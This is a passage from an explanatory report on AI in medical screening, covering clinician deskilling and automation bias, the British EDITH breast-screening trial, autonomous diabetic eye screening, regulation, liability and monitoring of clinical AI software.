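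Trainees are a separate concern because those who have always had the software have no earlier skill to recover. There is little evidence about them. The Japanese study excluded novices, and the least experienced Norwegians had already done at least 100 colonoscopies. They found more growths while they had AI but, after adjustment for differences between their patients, kept none of the gain when they worked without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports instead that endoscopists who trained with AI later did better on their own. But it covered only six people, and differences in talent could easily account for the result.

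### Following wrong advice

Deskilling affects how clinicians work without AI, whereas automation bias causes errors while they are using it. Even highly skilled clinicians can be prone to automation bias.

The classic medical experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues, published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

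| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than not when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the effect would probably be different in a clinic, where software errs less often and mistakes have consequences. The left-hand column also includes any benefit from correct suggestions, so the gap overstates how much the wrong ones reduced accuracy.

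Clinicians can also be misled when AI fails to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI did not mark, the typical reader found 71% without AI and 39% with it.

Newer experiments have found automation bias with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those with the planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower. If the whole difference came from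 the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Both groups had the model, so the trial measured the harm done by bad advice rather than by exposure to AI, which AI-Rx blames. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the training reduced the problem.

Physicians may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians had a language model's assessment of the patient before the consultation. A classification program was barely better than chance at distinguishing these physicians' notes from those of colleagues without the assessment. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the model's output. It suggests that they did not copy the assessment wholesale, but they may have paid little attention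 to it, and the result does not show whether they would have caught a serious error.

Advice from people can cause the same problem. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

### The clinician as a safeguard

Hospitals and lawmakers who require human oversight rely on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes. This works best when the clinician's errors are independent of the model's. Suppose software marks 85 of 100 cancers. If readers performed as they did in the eye-tracking study, they would find about 11 of the other 15 with the software off but only about 6 with it on, so they would miss about five more cancers.

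The software may still be worthwhile, because it can flag more than five cancers that readers would otherwise have missed. Radiologists with AI found more cancers overall in MASAI. But a hospital assessing the safety of readers working with AI cannot assume that they are as vigilant as they would be without it.

Some lost skills may not matter. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, they can deal with many complications without opening it. The comparison is fair for skills that technology has made unnecessary, but it does not yet apply to finding cancers or checking diagnoses, because hospitals still rely on clinicians to do both when the software fails.

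### Remedies

Clinicians can stay in practice by making their own judgement before they see the AI's, which also leaves a record of any disagreement. MASAI's radiologists did this in part, by first looking at each mammogram without the AI's marks, and so did the Kenyan clinicians who used AI Consult. But judging first does not prevent automation bias. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still gave up many correct answers. A clinic could ask a colleague to settle disagreements between the clinician and the AI, though this would take more staff time. In colonoscopy, the AI's boxes appear on live video, so judging first would mean inspecting the bowel twice.

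The Polish endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived, so if deskilling did occur, regular practice without AI was not enough to prevent it. If the software does find more adenomas, unaided days also mean that more adenomas are missed. Practising on recorded colonoscopies would avoid that harm, but it would not exercise the skill of steering the camera.

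Another idea is to warn clinicians when the model may be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this in a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians saw the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case, according to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences. Such signals can help only if confidence is usually low when the model is wrong, because a mistake made with high confidence would be shown in a reassuring colour.

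The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommends that endoscopists become competent in standard colonoscopy before they use AI, and that clinics keep monitoring performance afterwards (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*). This advice rests on expert consensus, not on trials of the training. Requiring basic competence first is still sensible for trainees, because it adds little burden and nobody has shown that they can acquire the skill with the software always on.

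Monitoring individual endoscopists for loss of skill is difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one endoscopist's adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and 800 from after. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A clinic could pool its endoscopists' results, but that would hide a decline in one of them.

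A measure that draws more information from each colonoscopy would need fewer colonoscopies. Northwestern University's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) describes software that assesses the quality of a colonoscopy from the video. If low scores turn out to predict missed adenomas, clinics could use a similar tool to check how thoroughly endoscopists search when detection software is off.

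## Who reads and who decides: replacing the second reader in British breast screening

In November 2026, Britain began recruiting for EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), a trial of AI as a replacement for one of the two people who read each mammogram. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for screening every three years. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports that about 2.1 million attend each year and that the NHS will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current method.

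### How EDITH works

The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), plans for 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. Most news reports round this up to nearly 700,000. EDITH randomises clinic days, so all the women screened at a centre on the same day have their mammograms read in the same way:

1. Two people read each mammogram, as they do now.
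2. One person reads it, and the AI then looks for cancers that the reader may have missed.
3. The AI scores it first. One person reads it if the score is low and two if it is high, and they can see the AI's result.

Disagreements about whether to recall a woman go to arbitration, in which another reader or a panel decides. In the third group, mammograms with a very high AI score also go to arbitration, whatever the readers thought.

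The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says that at least two people will make the "final decisions about cancer detection". This can be true only for women whose mammograms are flagged by a reader or the AI. If a single reader and the AI both classify a mammogram as normal, the woman gets the all-clear after only one person has looked at it.

Four AI companies are taking part, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported an original plan for five systems and an April 2025 start. Each centre uses one system, chosen at random. If the women divide evenly, each system will read mammograms from about 55,000 women in each AI group, roughly as many as in MASAI's AI group. But the centres serve different women and use different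 mammography machines, which makes a fair comparison hard, so the investigators will run all the systems on the same stored mammograms towards the end of the trial. In ESMO Daily Reporter's *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?*, the French oncologist Suzette Delaloge calls compatibility with different makes of machine crucial for widespread use.

The main outcomes are the rates of cancer detection and recall. The investigators consider detecting one extra cancer per 1,000 women a meaningful gain, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. With 220,000 women in each group, that means 220 more cancers detected and at most 440 more recalls.

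According to its registration, the trial will test whether the gain reaches one cancer per 1,000 women, not just whether it exceeds zero. If this is meant literally, an AI group would have to find about 1.5 more cancers per 1,000 to pass, which is more than MASAI's gain of 1.4. That estimate assumes readers now find about 8 per 1,000, which would make the margin of error at least 0.5 per 1,000. The investigators may only mean that they chose the trial's size to detect a gain of one per 1,000.

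A higher detection rate could reflect earlier diagnosis or overdiagnosis, and interval cancers help distinguish the two. EDITH will count interval cancers for three years after each screening. If 3 per 1,000 women have one, there will be about 660 cases in each group, compared with fewer than 100 per group in MASAI. With that many cases, a 12% fall, which was not statistically significant in MASAI, would have a better than even chance of reaching significance.

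Enrolment should end in November 2028, so the three-year counts cannot be complete before the end of 2031. The main analysis will come earlier, and the NHS may have to decide what to do before it knows whether AI reduces interval cancers.

### Safeguards and earlier British results

Women take part unless they opt out, in which case two people read their mammograms without AI. Two people also read any mammogram the AI cannot process, for example because of breast implants. The investigators still count these women in the group they were assigned to, so the results will include the AI's failures. For a short period after a centre joins, both readers continue as usual while the AI runs alongside them, so staff can check the set-up and get used to the AI's results.

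The information sheet warns that AI may lead to more recalls. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who leads the trial with Fiona Gilbert, told reporters that the researchers also want to avoid overdiagnosis.

The registration gives May 2026 as the date of first enrolment, but recruitment began at Cambridge in November. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed on 4 December that recruitment was under way.

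British evidence on AI has improved quickly. In 2021, a *BMJ* review by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that 34 of 36 systems in large studies were less accurate than a single radiologist. The information sheet now tells women that the trial's AI is as accurate as a human expert. O'Hare's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* describes NHS research on 175,000 women in which Google's system found more cancers than human readers and raised fewer false alarms. Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports on a Scottish study in which detection rose when a working screening service used AI.

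### How much time the second reader takes

The UK government's *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* suggests that success could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists. That is true only in the sense that each would gain a little time. Replacing the second reader everywhere would save about 2.1 million readings a year. At 50 readings an hour, the speed that MASAI's investigators assumed, this would save 42,000 hours, or the work of about 25 full-time staff. If 500 readers shared that time equally, each would gain less than two hours a week, and extra arbitration would use up some of it.

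This is still useful given the "huge shortfall" of radiologists that Gilbert describes and the 8% annual growth in imaging examinations. But the Royal College of Radiologists rightly warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that the trial will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Six ways to divide 10,000 mammograms

The table compares EDITH's three methods with three that give software more authority. The numbers for double reading, triage and clearing come from MASAI, and those for referral come from a German study described below.

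| Arrangement | Mammograms a person reads | Total readings by people | Missed cancers that nobody would catch at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 10,000 | About 20,700 | Those both readers pass as normal |
| AI as second reader | 10,000 | 10,000, plus arbitration | Those the reader and the AI both pass |
| AI decides between one reader and two | 10,000 | About 11,500 | Low-scoring cancers that the only reader passes |
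| AI clears low-risk mammograms alone | 2,400 | 4,800, plus arbitration | Any cancer among the 7,600 cleared |
| AI decides when confident and refers the rest | 3,700 | 3,700 | Any cancer the AI confidently clears |
| AI decides everything | 0 | 0 | Any cancer the AI clears |

As with EchoNext, follow-up tests identify most false alarms in all six arrangements, but a woman whose cancer is missed is not tested again until symptoms appear or her next screening is due.

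When AI is the second reader, the benefit depends on how far its mistakes overlap with the first reader's. Suppose the 10,000 mammograms include 80 cancers, of which the reader misses 20 and the AI misses 16. If their mistakes are unrelated, the AI will miss a fifth of the reader's 20, so both will miss four cancers. If the AI misses only cancers that the reader also misses, both will miss 16. An AI that is slightly less accurate than a second radiologist could therefore be more useful if it makes different mistakes. Arbitrators can also dismiss a cancer that the AI has correctly flagged.

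When AI assigns a mammogram only one reader because it scored low, knowing the score may make that reader less careful. EDITH lets readers see the score, as MASAI did, so automation bias could affect the group in which AI decides the number of readers more than the group in which the person reads first.

Screening programmes can reduce human reading most by letting software clear some mammograms that no person sees. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, about 76% of the AI group's examinations scored 1 to 7, and radiologists found only six cancers in them. If software had cleared all of these examinations, about 1.5 cancers per 10,000 women screened would have gone undetected at that visit, or 2.5% of those that screening found. Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describes a similar result from 30,724 stored Norwegian examinations, where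 AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If one person still read every mammogram, the cut could not exceed half, so a 70% cut means that many mammograms would have had no human reader.

These misses would be hard to monitor. A clinic that checked a random sample of cleared mammograms would have to read about 5,000 to find one cancer, judging by the rate in MASAI. Checking 5% of the cleared mammograms would usually find no cancers. Instead, the clinic would need to match its records with a cancer registry and wait for interval cancers to appear.

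AI can clear women or recommend recall when it is confident and leave the uncertain cases to a radiologist. Leibig and colleagues tested this arrangement on stored German mammograms in 2022. The software alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. But when it decided the 63% of cases it was most confident about and left the rest to the radiologist, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher and specificity 1.0 point higher than for the radiologist alone. Software that is less accurate than radiologists overall can therefore still improve results, provided its confidence is a good guide to when it is right.

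AI that decided alone which women to recall would need a different threshold from AI used for triage, because recalling every woman with the top score in the MASAI trial would have more than tripled the recall rate. A stricter threshold would result in fewer false alarms but more missed cancers.

### Diabetic eye screening

Software already makes some screening decisions alone. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months, without a doctor having to interpret the images.

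Abràmoff and colleagues tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, compared with specialist readers who had better images. The FDA authorised it for use with a particular camera in adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. People with symptoms such as persistent loss of vision should see a specialist instead. If the photographs are too poor to judge, the software displays an instruction to retake them or refer the patient.

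The same accuracy would be far too low for breast screening. About a quarter of the people in the trial had the disease, so roughly three-quarters of the software's referrals would be right. With 8 cancers per 1,000 women, only about 7% of referrals would be right. Retinopathy also usually worsens slowly, so annual tests provide another chance to find cases the software missed, whereas British women wait three years between mammograms. And many Americans with diabetes have no regular eye examination, so for them the alternative to software is often no test.

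Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme has used simpler software for more than a decade to clear photographs with no sign of disease, while people grade the rest. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. In both cases, the software is limited to the clearest negative results.

### American, European and British rules

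The FDA regulates software according to its intended use and has no separate approval route for autonomous systems. Software that replaces a doctor's judgement needs evidence for that use. IDx-DR went through a process for new kinds of device, and later eye systems could seek clearance by showing they were substantially equivalent to it. Clearance for software that assists a radiologist does not cover using it without one. Federal rules on mammography also require a qualified physician to interpret the images, so an American clinic could not replace its only reader with AI even if the FDA cleared a product for that use.

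Updates are a problem because they may change how a cleared model behaves. A 2022 US law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, though a change outside the plan may still need one.

The European Union's AI Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside body to assess it, as most diagnostic software does. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and ignore, override or stop the system. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. The Act does not require a person to read every image. It requires two people to confirm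 a result only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features.

The version passed in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028, so hospitals should check which date is in force. Existing medical device rules apply in the meantime.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees medical software in Great Britain, where the AI Act does not govern hospitals. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor their products in use and report serious problems. The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on whether products permitted for sale should enter the national screening programme, and EDITH should supply much of the evidence it needs. Regulations on medical X-rays also require a recorded clinical evaluation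 of every exposure by someone trained to evaluate it. Clearing mammograms with no human reader would probably require changing these rules or interpreting them differently.

### Who is liable

Doctors can be liable for negligence when their care falls below a reasonable professional standard and harms the patient. A radiologist's liability for overruling a correct AI or following a wrong one would therefore depend on whether the court found that a competent radiologist could reasonably have done the same. In England, the claim would usually be against the NHS trust that employs the radiologist.

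The AI's reading leaves a record that can make a radiologist's mistake look worse. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 American adults to judge a fictional radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. For the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient if the AI had found it, compared with 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. Participants sided with the patient about as often when the AI had also missed the abnormality as when the radiologist had used no AI. They judged the radiologist less harshly when they were told how often the AI raised false alarms.

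In an earlier experiment, Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor's treatment decision. Participants judged doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care as more reasonable than those who rejected it. But when the AI advised unusual care, rejecting the advice did not protect doctors in a similar way. Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors would hear from experts and discuss the evidence.

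Such verdicts could encourage readers to recall women they believe are healthy. An unnecessary recall seldom leads to a large claim, whereas a cancer that the AI flagged and the reader dismissed might. MASAI's radiologists overruled 61% of the software's highest-risk flags. If fear of being sued had stopped them, the trial would have had many more false alarms. EDITH sends very high scores to arbitration, so no reader is solely responsible for dismissing such a flag.

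Manufacturers may share the liability if their software is defective. A new European directive treats software as a product under liability law and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. When a system is autonomous, there may be no clinician to blame. The company behind IDx-DR, one such system, has accepted liability for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance.

### Setting up and monitoring the software

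A study from north-east Scotland shows why clinics have to test AI on their own mammograms. De Vries and colleagues ran a commercial system on three years of stored images (*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, 2023). At the threshold fixed in advance, it would have recalled 48% of the women. Adjusting the threshold on local data brought this down to 13%, still well above the 5% that the clinic's readers had recalled. During the study period, an update to the mammography machines' software also roughly tripled the AI's recall rate, although the AI had not changed, so the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each version of that software.

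A clinic can notice within days if an AI starts flagging far more mammograms than usual. If the AI normally flags 100 of the 1,000 mammograms it reads each week, chance will rarely take the number outside 80 to 120, so a jump to 300 would be obvious. A fall in sensitivity, the share of cancers the AI flags, is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 75%, a clinic would need about 250 cancers from before the change and 250 from after it. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women screened, each set would take about 31 weeks to collect, and the cancers missed at screening might not come to light for up to three years.

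Clinics can shorten the wait by keeping a set of stored mammograms with known outcomes and running them through the AI after each update. This would catch a change in the AI, but not a change in how the mammography machines produce new images. To detect that, a clinic has to compare the AI's scores from before and after an equipment update. EDITH's investigators plan to develop a monitoring method for national use, and will record how often the AI fails to read an image.

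A clinic also needs a plan for outages. In EDITH, the company CIMAR hosts the AI on a secure online service, so a network fault could stop the AI while the clinic is still taking mammograms. The simplest response is to go back to double reading, but a clinic staffed for 11,500 readings a month would then have to do nearly 21,000. It would need extra readers on call or would have to delay results. If the AI had replaced people for years, the clinic might no longer have enough trained readers to do either.

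### Whether a person should read every mammogram

According to Zhang, Gilbert wants to know whether AI can make reading more efficient while doctors keep checking the results. Patients seem to want doctors to keep checking too. In the EchoNext survey, far more emergency patients were comfortable with the AI if a physician reviewed its recommendation. A human reader can also notice a poor image, compare a mammogram with an earlier one or recognise a scar.

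By contrast, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that it is usually better to assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have the radiologist use the AI's prediction. In their experiment, radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw an AI's predictions for chest X-rays, partly because they gave the AI too little weight. The cardiologists who used EchoNext's score also did worse than EchoNext alone, which supports this view.

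A human check can also reduce false alarms while dismissing cancers that the AI found. Suppose AI recommends recalling 300 of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and a reader dismisses 150 of the recommendations, including those for six women with cancer. The reader spares 144 healthy women a recall but delays six diagnoses. If the AI missed no other cancers, the share of correct decisions rises from 97.6% to 99.0%, yet many people would consider this a poor trade.

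For breast screening, the case for a human reader is stronger at present, because MASAI is a large randomised trial of radiologists working with AI and there is no equivalent trial of AI working alone. EDITH will not fill that gap, since someone reads every mammogram, but it could show how many cancers would be missed if nobody read the lowest-scoring mammograms. At the rate in MASAI, readers would find about 33 cancers among the low-scoring mammograms of the 220,000 women in the third group. The investigators could then use the size and grade of those cancers to judge how much harm a delay would have done.
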